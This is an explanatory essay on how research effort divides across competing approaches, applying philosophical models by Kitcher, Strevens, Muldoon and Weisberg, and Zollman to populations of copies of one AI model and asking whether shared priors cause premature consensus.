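# Division of cognitive labor and premature consensus in populations of AI researchers

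## What the question is and the ideas it needs

The division of cognitive labor is the way a community's researchers are spread across different problems, theories or methods. Since around 1990, philosophers of science have used mathematical models and historical cases to argue that a community often does better when its members work on different approaches for a while, even if they all think the same approach looks best. These philosophers had human scientists in mind, but AI companies now run many copies of a single model on research work. It is an open question whether such a population has the variety that human communities have partly by accident.

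Suppose a laboratory sets a hundred copies of one model to work on what starts Parkinson's disease. The copies can read the literature, analyse patient data and order experiments. They consider three explanations: a protein called alpha-synuclein forms clumps that kill nerve cells, the mitochondria that supply those cells with energy fail first, or the immune system attacks the cells. The laboratory asks each copy separately how likely each explanation is, and all the copies give roughly the same answer, say 60 percent for the protein, 25 for the mitochondria and 15 for the immune system. Each copy then sensibly starts on the protein, the explanation it rates most likely.

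Nobody in this example reasons badly, but the laboratory ends up with a hundred researchers on one line of work, even though the copies themselves estimate a 40 percent chance that the answer lies elsewhere. A hundred human neurologists would probably have spread out more. Some would have trained under a mitochondria specialist, some would own equipment that suits only one kind of experiment, a few would be stubborn, and a few would have noticed that it is easier to make a name where nobody else is working.

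### Pursuit, exploration and consensus

Philosophers distinguish believing that an approach is correct from working on it, which they call pursuit. An oil company with two rigs may send the second one to the second-best site, because two rigs on the same spot find little more than one. In the same way a copy that gives the mitochondria only 25 percent could sensibly work on them if ninety-nine others were already busy with the protein, a thought that Philip Kitcher turned into a mathematical model in 1990. So agreement in belief does not have to produce agreement in pursuit. Whether copies of a model would actually spread out, without anyone telling them to, is a separate matter and an empirical one. ("Belief", for a copy, means no more than the estimate it would give and act on.)

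A second pair of ideas, exploration and exploitation, comes from the theory of repeated choice. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing a machine of unknown value is exploration, and playing the one that has paid best so far is exploitation. Decision theorists have workable strategies for a lone gambler, such as playing the best-looking machine most of the time, sometimes trying another at random, and doing so less often as results accumulate. The problem is harder for a scientific community. Everyone benefits from exploration, but only those who do it risk spending years on an idea that fails, so most scientists would rather leave it to a colleague.

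Consensus is often good. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer, and they came to agree after researchers had tested rival explanations. Consensus is premature when a community settles on one approach before the alternatives have been fairly tested, so that it may miss a better one. The hundred copies would reach premature consensus if they treated the question as settled after a few encouraging protein studies, when they had hardly studied the mitochondria.

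The philosophers recommend transient diversity, meaning variety in what a community pursues that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. An example would be sixty copies spending a year on the protein, twenty-five on the mitochondria and fifteen on the immune system, then all moving to whichever line had done best. The eventual agreement matters as much as the variety. While the variety lasts, somebody has to spend time on approaches that turn out worse, and in medicine some patients get the weaker treatment. A community can also get stuck in disagreement and never use what it learned by exploring.

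### What copies share and where they can differ

Copies are instances of one AI model with the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Because they have the same weights, they also have the same reading of the literature, habits of reasoning and hunches about what is worth trying. These are their shared priors, the beliefs and habits that every copy brings to a problem before seeing any results.

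The copies can still differ in instructions. Whoever runs them can tell one to begin with mitochondria and another to distrust the standard protein studies. Giving each agent a different starting direction is called seeding. The copies can also differ in memory. A copy that has spent two weeks on mitochondrial data can draw on the record of that work, so it will answer some questions differently from a fresh copy.

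The last source of difference is random sampling. A language model draws each piece of text from a set of probabilities, so two copies with identical instructions can produce different proposals. If the model proposes the protein nine times in ten, about ten of a hundred fresh copies will propose something else. But an approach that the model would propose once in ten thousand tries has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among the hundred. Sampling therefore adds variety mainly among ideas that the model already rates as plausible, and does much less for the ideas at issue here, which all of the copies underrate. A copy that does draw an unusual idea may also drop it on a second look, because it evaluates the idea with the same weights as every other copy.

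### The argument for worry

The case that populations of copies are in danger of premature consensus has five steps, and each has a main reply.

1. Copies share priors, so if nobody intervenes they rank the available approaches in much the same order. The reply is that the people in charge can seed them, as the nine agents in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) each got a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start.

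2. They share results fast. One copy can post a finding to a common forum and the rest can read it within moments, where human scientists often wait months for a journal. Against this, fast sharing spreads good news as quickly as bad and saves ninety-nine copies from repeating a failure.

3. Evidence about an approach comes only from pursuing it. Another experiment on protein clumps does not tell anyone whether mitochondria fail first. This is too strong as it stands, critics can answer, because approaches overlap and work on one often turns up evidence about its rivals.

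4. So a population of copies tends to drop good approaches early: an approach that looks second-best, or that starts with bad luck, loses all its researchers at the same time. But copies that agree about everything can also agree to split up, and a laboratory can assign them topics in a way that no funding agency can assign topics to professors.

5. Open-ended inquiry suffers most, because no fixed score shows what the copies have missed. A team working to raise a benchmark score can see that it is stuck at 60 percent, and a team explaining a disease has no such number to look at. Then again, a visible score is also what draws everyone to the current leader, so its absence might slow the rush.

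Step 4 follows from the first three only if we also assume that each copy works on whatever it currently rates highest, and much of the disagreement is about how likely that assumption is to hold. Human scientists often work on something else, out of rivalry or obstinacy, or because a grant commits them to a topic for another three years. Copies have fewer such reasons and can change topic with little effort. But they will also work on something else if somebody instructs them to, or if they work out that the group needs them elsewhere.

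### Two causes that call for different remedies

Steps 1 and 2 describe separate causes of crowding. Copies may crowd onto one approach because they start out thinking alike, or because they react together to the same news. A small calculation shows how one cause can occur without the other.

We can treat each study as one play of a slot machine, which either succeeds or fails. Protein studies succeed 55 percent of the time and mitochondria studies 70 percent, but nobody knows these rates. The protein has the longer record, so every copy starts with 30 successes in 50 studies for the protein (60 percent) and 2 in 5 for the mitochondria (40 percent). Each copy adds new results to these tallies and works on whichever approach has the higher observed success rate.

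All hundred copies start on the protein. As results come in, their estimate for it falls from 60 percent towards the true 55, still well above the 40 percent for the mitochondria. The mitochondria tally stays at 2 in 5 even after a million studies, because none of them is about mitochondria. Stopping the copies from talking to one another would barely help, because a copy working alone would need about 26 protein failures in a row before it tried the mitochondria. Shared priors cause this problem by themselves, so the remedy has to give the group different starting points, through seeding, a second model with different training, or people who choose the directions.

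Suppose the laboratory now assigns ten of the copies to the mitochondria for one study each, while the other ninety stay on the protein and everyone sees all the results. If 50 of the 90 protein studies succeed, which is about the expected number, the protein's record becomes 80 successes in 140 studies, or 57 percent. The mitochondria overtake the protein if at least seven of their ten studies succeed, which happens 65 percent of the time. The whole population then moves to the better approach after a single round, which is a strong point in favour of sharing results. In the other 35 percent of cases, all hundred copies work on the protein and the better approach is abandoned after ten studies.

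That loss comes from sharing results, and it can be reduced by more seeding at the start or by making the group slower to react. If the ten copies keep to their approach for three studies each before anyone compares tallies, the chance of losing the better approach falls from 35 percent to about 8, but ninety copies spend two more rounds on the worse approach. Kevin Zollman found that simulated communities with fewer lines of communication were likewise slower but more accurate, a result now called the Zollman effect. Scientists sometimes limit communication on purpose. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which made the first picture of a black hole, had four teams build their images in isolation before comparing them, so that no early image could influence the other teams.

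Each remedy does little about the other cause. Isolation doesn't help if the copies would all choose the protein anyway, and the effect of seeding fades quickly if every copy reads the same forum and drops its own line at the first disappointment. The causes also reinforce each other over time, because copies that read the same results build up the same memories and lose one of the few ways they could differ. To find out which cause is at work in a group, one can run the copies without contact. If they still choose alike, their priors are enough to explain it.

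### How much research AI agents do now

Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to company figures (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). About 30,000 agents were running there at any moment, and they delegated tasks to one another and corrected one another's mistakes over a shared message system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

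So the fast exchange of step 2 already exists on a large scale, but at OpenAI, at least, humans still largely choose the research directions, which is where shared priors would do most harm. Step 5 is harder to check against current practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, but warned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders cannot examine the estimate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic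 in October 2026* (2026). The estimate covers only progress that can be scored, so it does not show whether agents have widened or narrowed the search on questions without a score.

### Which evidence can test which step

Mathematical models bear on step 4. They can show when researchers who agree on the odds should still divide among different approaches, and what would lead them to do so. Simulations of scientists who share results test the link from step 2 to step 4, because a programmer can remove a line of communication and leave everything else unchanged. Simulations of research as a search for the highest point in a landscape of possible approaches also test step 4. They include thousands of approaches, whereas a bandit problem usually has two or three.

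Historical cases are the best check on step 3, because historians can examine whether a neglected approach had to wait until someone took it up again or whether evidence for it came from elsewhere. They also bear on step 5, because historians can score approaches in hindsight, which scientists at the time could not do. Publication data on scientists who all consult the same AI system test step 1 indirectly, because the scientists themselves differ. Experiments in which networked groups of people search for a hidden optimum test step 2 with participants who do not share weights. Experimenters can test steps 1 and 2 separately with language model agents by running the same copies with and without contact. Teams of AI agents doing real research test steps 1 to 4 together, but the best-documented team is a poor test of step 5 because its designers chose a problem with a single objective score.

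## Mathematical models of how to divide researchers among approaches

Philosophers have modeled how to divide a fixed number of researchers among rival approaches, while economists have modeled how much faster discoveries come as the number of researchers grows, after subtracting something for duplicated work. In the philosophers' basic models, researchers start out agreeing on each approach's odds of success and don't react to one another's results, so any crowding comes from their shared priors.

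### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist better odds, so every chemist uses it, and the structure remains undiscovered.

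To work out how many should have used method II, one has to know what extra workers do for a method. Kitcher supposes that there are N workers and gives each method a return function p_i(n), the chance that method i delivers the answer if n people work on it. The simpler of his two versions is

p_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn))

The constant p_i is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p_i as workers are added. With p_i = 0.6 and k = 0.1, one worker has a 6 percent chance of success, ten have 38 percent and fifty have 59.6 percent. Another fifty add less than half a percentage point.

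Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of finding the structure is then p1(n) + p2(N − n), and it peaks where one more worker would add the same amount to either method:

p1·k·e^(−kn) = p2·k·e^(−k(N−n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the community optimum, the number of workers who should be on method I:

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

The optimal number of workers on method I is less than the total, N, whenever ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN, and the remaining workers should then use method II. This condition is easier to meet when there are many workers (large N), when the methods respond quickly to effort (large k), or when the ceilings p1 and p2 are close together.

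With p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.3, k = 0.1 and a hundred chemists, the optimum is about 53 on method I and 47 on method II. The community then succeeds with probability 0.89, compared with 0.60 if everyone uses method I. The split is nearly even, although method I is twice as promising, because fifty chemists already bring method I close to its maximum probability of success and more would add little. With the same p1, p2 and k, a community of seven should all use method I, but an eighth chemist would do slightly more good on method II.

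Dropping the assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed changes the size of the gain a lot, but not the direction of the result. Kitcher calls the assumption nontrivial but says that dropping it only lengthens the algebra and leaves the conclusions qualitatively similar. If the methods succeed or fail independently of each other, the same splits give the following chances.

| Chemists on methods I and II | Success if both methods cannot work | Success if the methods are independent |
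|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 68 and 32 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 53 and 47 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The gain from dividing researchers falls from 29 percentage points to 12. It would vanish if method II worked only when method I did, as might happen if both rested on the same mistaken assumption. Most of the gain in either column comes from having a modest group on the second method, and the exact split matters much less.

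Theories need a slightly different treatment, because Kitcher counts a community that has put everyone on a false theory as worse off than one that is still undecided. He gives two rival theories probabilities q1 and q2 that add up to one. A community gains u1 if everyone works on the true theory and loses u1 if everyone works on the false one. If it divides and settles the dispute it gains a smaller amount, u2. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it. Provided both theories get enough workers, dividing is better when

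p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

Kitcher imagines chemists all dropping the phlogiston theory of burning when the odds against it are only 51 to 49. At those odds, the right-hand side is only 0.02·u1, so almost any prospect of settling the question justifies keeping both theories going. At 90 to 10 it is 0.8·u1, and the community should usually commit to the favored theory. Diversity loses its value as the evidence comes to favor one theory strongly, which is the reason for wanting it to be transient.

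### Truth-seekers and prize-seekers

Kitcher's chemists choose method I because each wants to be using the method that yields the answer. A chemist who ignores her colleagues compares the chances of success with one worker on each method, which are 6 percent for method I and 3 percent for the other. If she knows that ninety-nine others are already using method I, she compares 60 percent with 3 percent and has even more reason to join them.

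She would add far more to the group by working on method II. The hundredth worker on method I raises the community's chance of success by about three in a million, while the first worker on method II raises it by almost three in a hundred. Kitcher thinks that defining a rational scientist as someone who chooses the method where she adds most would only relabel the problem, since few people are that altruistic.

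Kitcher then describes a neighbouring country whose chemists are ruthless egoists. They care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore p_i(n)/n, the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all hundred use method I, each has a 0.6 percent chance. Someone who moves alone to method II has a 2.9 percent chance, so she switches, and others follow until nobody would gain by switching. This leaves 68 chemists on method I and 32 on method II, close to Kitcher's approximation for method I, p1·N/(p1 + p2), which gives 67. (Kitcher credits the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why sex ratios settle near one to one as an influence.) Although the chemists care only about the prize, their community succeeds with probability 0.89, less than one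 percentage point below the optimum.

They don't always manage it. Kitcher's second return function is S-shaped: the first few workers achieve little, a critical mass achieves a lot, and latecomers again add little. If m is the number of workers at which a method reaches its ceiling, then up to that point

p_i(n) = p_i(3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

Suppose m is 30 and the other numbers stay as before. With everyone on method I, each chemist has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to method II alone would have only a 0.1 percent chance, so no one switches. Seven who switched together would still be slightly worse off, but eight would be better off. Others would then have reason to follow, until 67 chemists were on one method, 33 were on the other and the community's chance of success was 0.90. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, because a director who switches methods takes her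 students with her, and together they are a large enough group to make method II worthwhile.

Kitcher says that large communities are the ones that get stuck, but this depends on his assumption that the critical mass is a fixed share of the community. If a method needs 30 people regardless of the community's size, a community of a thousand chemists does not get stuck, because each member has only a 0.06 percent chance of the prize on method I, and even someone who switches methods alone has a better chance.

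### Strevens on the priority rule

Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, rather than splitting it equally among everyone who used the right method. Sociologists call this custom the priority rule. Michael Strevens defended it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way to allocate researchers. He argued that a second discovery of the same fact brings society little benefit, so it makes sense to reward it little. According to Romero's summary of the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), the winner takes all the credit because the winner contributes all the benefit.

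Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for what they add to their own programme's chance of success, whether or not another programme succeeds first. Both schemes divide researchers among programmes, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger one. For example, suppose two programmes succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, independently and equally fast. Under the priority rule, the stronger programme earns the credit with probability 0.51 and the weaker one with probability 0.21, because each comes second half the time when both succeed. These probabilities are 15 percent below the stronger programme's chance of success and 30 percent below the weaker's, so the rule makes the stronger programme relatively more attractive. Strevens considers this shift an improvement because it brings the community closer to the optimal division of researchers.

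The argument for dividing researchers is much stronger when adding people can't make a wrong approach work. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, extend Strevens's model with their own return functions for a community of a hundred. The best split, 70 people on one programme and 30 on the other, succeeds with probability 0.92, but putting all hundred on the better programme succeeds with probability 0.91. With their functions, the probability of success approaches 1 as people are added, so enough people can make nearly any approach work. In the example with Kitcher's chemists, by contrast, method I is a dead end four times in ten no matter how many people try it.

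Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how strongly the priority rule favors the winner in practice. They found 1,611 races in which teams of structural biologists had independently worked out the same structure, usually a protein, before either could see the other's work. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 percent of the pair's total, whereas a winner-takes-all rule would give it nothing. The biologists expected a penalty of 59 percent. Since people choose projects by the reward they expect, their incentives may be closer to Strevens's winner-takes-all assumption than the actual citation gap is, but still well short of it.

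The priority rule also has side effects. In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, scientists heard about discoveries through a social network, so when two made the same discovery, well-connected people got the credit more often. Newcomers chose programmes partly by where people like them had been getting credit, and the community drifted away from the 70–30 optimum despite starting there. Strevens later looked for conditions under which the rule leads to herding, meaning many more people on one programme than is best (*Herding and the quest for credit*, 2013). Romero objects that the first team contributes everything only if its finding is true. He cites a project in which other researchers repeated published psychology experiments and only about 39 percent of the findings held up. When findings are that unreliable, a second team on the same question is useful because it checks the first, and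 a rule that gives it no credit discourages such checks.

### What the scientists would have to know

A prize can spread scientists across projects only if they can work out their own odds of winning it. To do that, they need to know how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on the effort put into it. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) examines what happens when scientists know less than this.

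One simulation placed 500 scientists at random on a 35-by-35 surface, where distance represented the difficulty of hearing about each other's work. Each scientist could see what colleagues within a certain radius were doing, estimated how much she would add to each of two projects, and joined the one with the higher expected reward. The projects had the same ceiling and the same payoff, but one needed more people to reach that ceiling. At a radius of 24, everyone saw everyone, and the community divided itself much as Kitcher and Strevens had predicted. At a radius of 12 or less, most scientists worked on the easier project, which was a bad allocation for a community of that size. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder one.

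A scientist who sees twelve colleagues on the easy project acts as if there were only twelve, so she overrates what a thirteenth would add. Muldoon and Weisberg argue against treating the twelve as a sample and scaling up, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar things, which would bias the sample, and few know how large their field is. For example, Hill and Stein's biologists work in a secretive field, and most of the teams that lost a race found out about their rivals unexpectedly, near the end.

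In a second test, every scientist could see all the others, but they disagreed about how easy the projects were. Their estimates were right on average. This did less damage, putting between 1 and 7 percent of the scientists on the wrong project, and up to 12 percent when one project was much easier than the other. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two problems, disagreement brought the allocation closer to the optimum at a radius between 5 and 9, because some scientists overrated the harder project and went to work on it.

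So the claim that self-interest spreads scientists out well is fragile, and depends most on their knowing what others are doing. Somebody should still work on method II, but the objection casts doubt on whether prize-seeking alone would lead anyone to do so.

### Copies, and a planner to direct them

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so applying their models to copies of one AI model is an inference. Copies seem closer to Kitcher's chemists than any group of people is. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that scientists would ever have the same expectations about a project, because they could think of no mechanism that would coordinate those expectations. Shared weights are such a mechanism, but they don't make the expectations more accurate.

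Human researchers pursue different approaches partly because they disagree. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's remark that differing estimates might be enough to lead scientists to take different paths, even if they care only about the truth. Viola adds that scientists may also agree on the wrong answer, and that other motives might then prevent disaster. Copies of an AI model start with little of that disagreement. They also have no prize to compete for unless a developer creates one, for instance by dividing the credit for a success among all the copies that worked on the successful method.

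A developer may not need a prize, though. It could instruct each copy of its AI to work where it adds most to the group's chance of success, which is the altruism that Kitcher found unrealistic in people. It could also easily supply the information that the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's model lacked, by keeping a register of what every copy is doing.

If a hundred copies consult the register at the same moment and reason in the same way, they will all see that no one is using method II and all move to it. To avoid this, they have to choose one after another, as the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation do, or choose at random. If each copy uses a random number generator to pick method II with probability 0.47, the group will usually end up within five or ten workers of the optimal division, which is almost as good.

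It is simpler still to assign the copies to approaches. Kitcher illustrates the community's point of view with a "philosopher-monarch" who always knows how good each theory is and decides what every scientist works on. A laboratory that runs copies has most of that control. It can start the copies in different directions and move thirty of them at once if a method needs a critical mass. Viola stresses that human scientists find it hard to switch methods, so much so that a community has to plan its division of labor when it trains and hires. Copies mostly avoid this difficulty.

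The laboratory does not have the ruler's perfect judgement, and how much that matters depends on what it is wrong about. Dividing researchers is good protection against misjudging which approach is better. Suppose the laboratory has the two ceilings the wrong way round, so that method II is really the one with 0.6. The 53–47 split still succeeds with probability 0.89, whereas putting everyone on method I would succeed with probability 0.30.

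A mistake about k is harder to guard against. If the methods respond twenty times more slowly than the planner thinks (k = 0.005), a hundred copies are too few to get near either ceiling. All of them should then work on method I, which gives a 0.24 chance of success, compared with 0.20 for the 53–47 split. So before dividing the copies, the planner needs a rough idea of how many an approach can absorb before extra ones stop helping. A laboratory may be able to measure this by putting five copies on one problem and fifty on a similar one. It is harder to find out whether two approaches would fail for the same reason, and if the planner asks the copies, they will all tend to overlook the same shared assumption.

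The planner also needs a list of approaches. In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) lists a fixed set of projects as one of the conditions for exact results like those of Kitcher and Strevens. Landscape models of research relax this condition. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) includes the invention of theories in its model. Scientists divide their labor between inventing theories and working on existing ones, so a community that only works on existing theories never produces a new one. A theory becomes more attractive as more people currently work on it, and less attractive as it accumulates contributions. Starting a new theory is always an option and has a fixed value. The simulated community repeatedly gathers on a theory, exhausts it and moves on to new ones.

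This may be the weakest point of central planning in a laboratory staffed by copies of one model. If the planner gets the list of approaches from the copies, it will contain the approaches that their shared weights make likely, and the planner will not assign any researchers to an approach that is missing from it.

### The duplication penalty

Economists' growth models represent crowding among researchers with a single number, λ (lambda). Progress depends on research effort L raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is below 1, researchers partly repeat each other's work, so their effective effort, L^λ, grows more slowly than their number. A hundred times as many researchers give 10 times the effective effort at λ = 0.5 and about 32 times at λ = 0.75.

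Recent forecasts of AI-driven research contain this term. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" and writes the speed of AI progress as

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, δ is a constant and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has a similar equation, in which AI researchers simply join the human ones in the total for labor. Whether a thousand of them think alike makes no difference there, except through λ, which the paper describes as a potential parallelization penalty.

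*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4. It forecasts that a decade of growth in AI research effort would bring technology in general to around 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. This figure depends less on λ alone than on the ratio λ/β, because in equations of this kind technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The forecast is based on an earlier estimate for the American economy that has no duplication penalty (λ = 1) and a β of 3.1. The ratio is 0.32 in that estimate and 0.31 in the forecast. Data on past growth mainly constrain the ratio, so a forecaster who assumes more duplication also has to assume that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly. The penalty has a larger effect when the number of researchers jumps. If a laboratory suddenly has a hundred times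 as many, progress at first speeds up 32 times with λ at 3/4, and a hundred times without a penalty.

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. In his model, this requires two numbers to exceed 1, and λ is a factor in both. The first, which he estimates at 3.45, concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The second, which he estimates at 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), concerns efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

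The second number is so close to 1 that a modest change in duplication could change the result. Tadepalli calibrates the model on past progress, and people did most of that research. If copies of one AI model duplicate each other's work more than people do, so that λ is 10 percent lower, the central estimate falls to 0.96 and progress eventually slows down. If good planning makes them duplicate less, the estimate rises. Nobody has measured λ for populations of copies, and either change would be small compared with the width of the estimate's interval.

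λ is also probably not a fixed property of research. In the example with Kitcher's chemists, going from ten workers to a hundred multiplies the chance of success by 1.6 if everyone uses method I and by 2.3 if the community divides optimally. If we treat the chance of success as research output, these gains correspond to a λ of about 0.20 and 0.37, respectively. Only the division of labor differs between the two cases.

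L raised to a power also grows without limit as L increases. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory that runs a hundred times as many copies gets ten times the effective effort, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Tadepalli makes a related objection to the standard model, under which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore includes tasks that no amount of AI labor can do until the AI improves. Kitcher's ceilings are a different kind of limit. With them, a million chemists using method I would still fail four times in ten. A forecast that only raises L to a power, however low, is too optimistic for a population that has settled on a single approach.

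## Simulations of scientists who share results

Kitcher's chemists agree on the odds at the start and never see a result that changes them. In practice, scientists read one another's findings as they work, so a community that has divided its labor sensibly may still converge on one method after a few promising early results. Philosophers have studied this using bandit problems in which several gamblers play at once and each sees the results of some of the others. These simulations assume that the scientists start with different beliefs, which isn't true of copies of one AI model.

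### Zollman's first model

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The old treatment is so familiar that using it again provides no evidence about which is better. Researchers A, B, C and D think the new treatment has a 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent chance, respectively, of being better. Each uses the treatment they favor, so only C and D try the new one.

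Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D each get a mildly disappointing result, which has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Bayes' rule tells each researcher to multiply their odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6 for every such result. D started at 66 percent, and the two results bring her down to 46 percent. C is down to 32 percent, and A and B are lower still. Now all four use the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never go back. The chance that both results are disappointing is 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still be at 56 percent and would have run another trial.

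To see whether this happens in general, Zollman simulated a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had published in 1998. The old method succeeds 50 percent of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In every round, each scientist tries the method they favor 1,000 times, sees the results of their neighbors in a network, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule. The run ends in failure if everyone favors the old method, and in success if everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

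Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees only the results of their two neighbors. The wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each community size, the cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order for speed was the reverse.

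He then ran every possible network of up to six people and again found that networks with a larger share of the possible links succeeded less often. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks would have split in two if he had removed any one link. The differences were modest, since all the six-person networks succeeded roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. Gaining the last few percentage points could take hundreds of extra rounds.

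An unlucky result does more damage in a dense network because everyone sees it at once. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. The complete network was also almost three times as likely to lose its last user of the new method, because sharing had pulled everyone's beliefs toward the middle, where one more bad result could make them abandon it. In a sparse network, only a scientist's neighbors see a bad result, so a few people elsewhere keep testing the new method until better data arrive. These networks are slow because good results also reach only neighbors.

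Zollman offers this as an alternative to Kitcher's solution, which needs some scientists to work on a method they think inferior because the prize is easier to win there. Zollman's scientists all work on what they think is best, and the labor stays divided for a while because they have seen different evidence.

### Two unknown methods and the problem of lock-in

In the first model, the scientists know that the new method has one of only two success rates. In Zollman's second model, from 2010, they don't know either method's rate, and each could be anything between 0 and 1. He had in mind the decades when doctors dismissed bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers after one influential study.

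A scientist's belief about a method is now a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates that two numbers, α and β, fix completely. It is easiest to think of α as successes and β as failures that the scientist has in mind before the simulation starts. The estimated success rate is

α / (α + β)

and after s successes in n trials Bayes' rule simply adds the new results to the old numbers:

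α becomes α + s, and β becomes β + n − s

For each scientist and each method, Zollman drew the starting α and β at random between 0 and 4. These values are small compared with the 1,000 trials in a round, so the first results from a method outweigh the scientist's starting belief about it. The true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. In each round every scientist used the method with the higher estimate, ignoring what they might learn from the other. Zollman calls such scientists myopic and thinks this fits people whose tenure and grants depend on current successes. After 10,000 rounds he checked whether all of them had found the better method. This again happened most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel, and least often in the complete network.

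Myopic choice can go wrong even with a single scientist. In Zollman's example, method 1 succeeds 80 percent of the time and method 2 succeeds 75 percent of the time, but the scientist's initial estimates are 0.25 and 0.75. Starting values of α = 1 and β = 3 for method 1, and α = 3 and β = 1 for method 2, would give those estimates. She uses method 2, and in a typical first round it succeeds in 750 of 1,000 trials. Her estimate for method 2 is then 753/1,004, or 0.75, and her estimate for method 1 remains 0.25 because she has not tried it. She would switch only if method 2 succeeded fewer than 248 times in 1,000, which is more than thirty standard deviations below what she should expect. She will use method 2 forever, even though her belief about it is accurate.

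If a colleague happens to start out believing that method 1 is better, and she can see his results, one round of his work will persuade her to switch to it. Diversity in the second model comes from these random starting beliefs, and limited communication only helps to preserve it.

Zollman found that stubbornness can also preserve diversity. In communities of seven, he raised the upper limit on the starting α and β from 4 into the thousands. A scientist whose α and β add up to 7,000 behaves as if she had already seen seven rounds of her own results, so it takes a lot of evidence to change her mind. With limits up to about 1,000, the networks kept the same order of reliability. Around 3,000, the three networks were about equally reliable, and all did somewhat worse than the best network at low or high limits. Beyond that the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable.

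The reversal has two causes. Stubborn scientists don't abandon a method after one bad round, so fast communication in the complete network no longer makes the community settle too early. In the cycle, however, stubborn scientists hear so little that many communities still disagree after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counts as failure. Either sparse communication or stubbornness can keep a community from settling too early, but both together can keep it from settling at all. The phrase "transient diversity" comes from this result.

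### How far the result holds

The scientists in these models face a very hard problem. A method that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time will fall short of 500 successes in 1,000 trials about 46 percent of the time, so one scientist's results for a round are hardly better than a coin toss at showing whether the method beats 50 percent. Such a misleading round happens about a quarter of the time if the true rate is 51 percent, and 3 percent of the time if it is 53 percent.

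Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the first model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each, for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They measured the Zollman effect by subtracting the complete network's success rate from the cycle's. For six scientists and 1,000 trials a round, an earlier draft (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner 2016) reports an effect of about 2 percentage points when the better method succeeds 51 percent of the time, and effectively zero from 53 percent upward. In the published version, which has ten scientists, the effect is under 2 points at 51 percent and gone by 52.5 percent.

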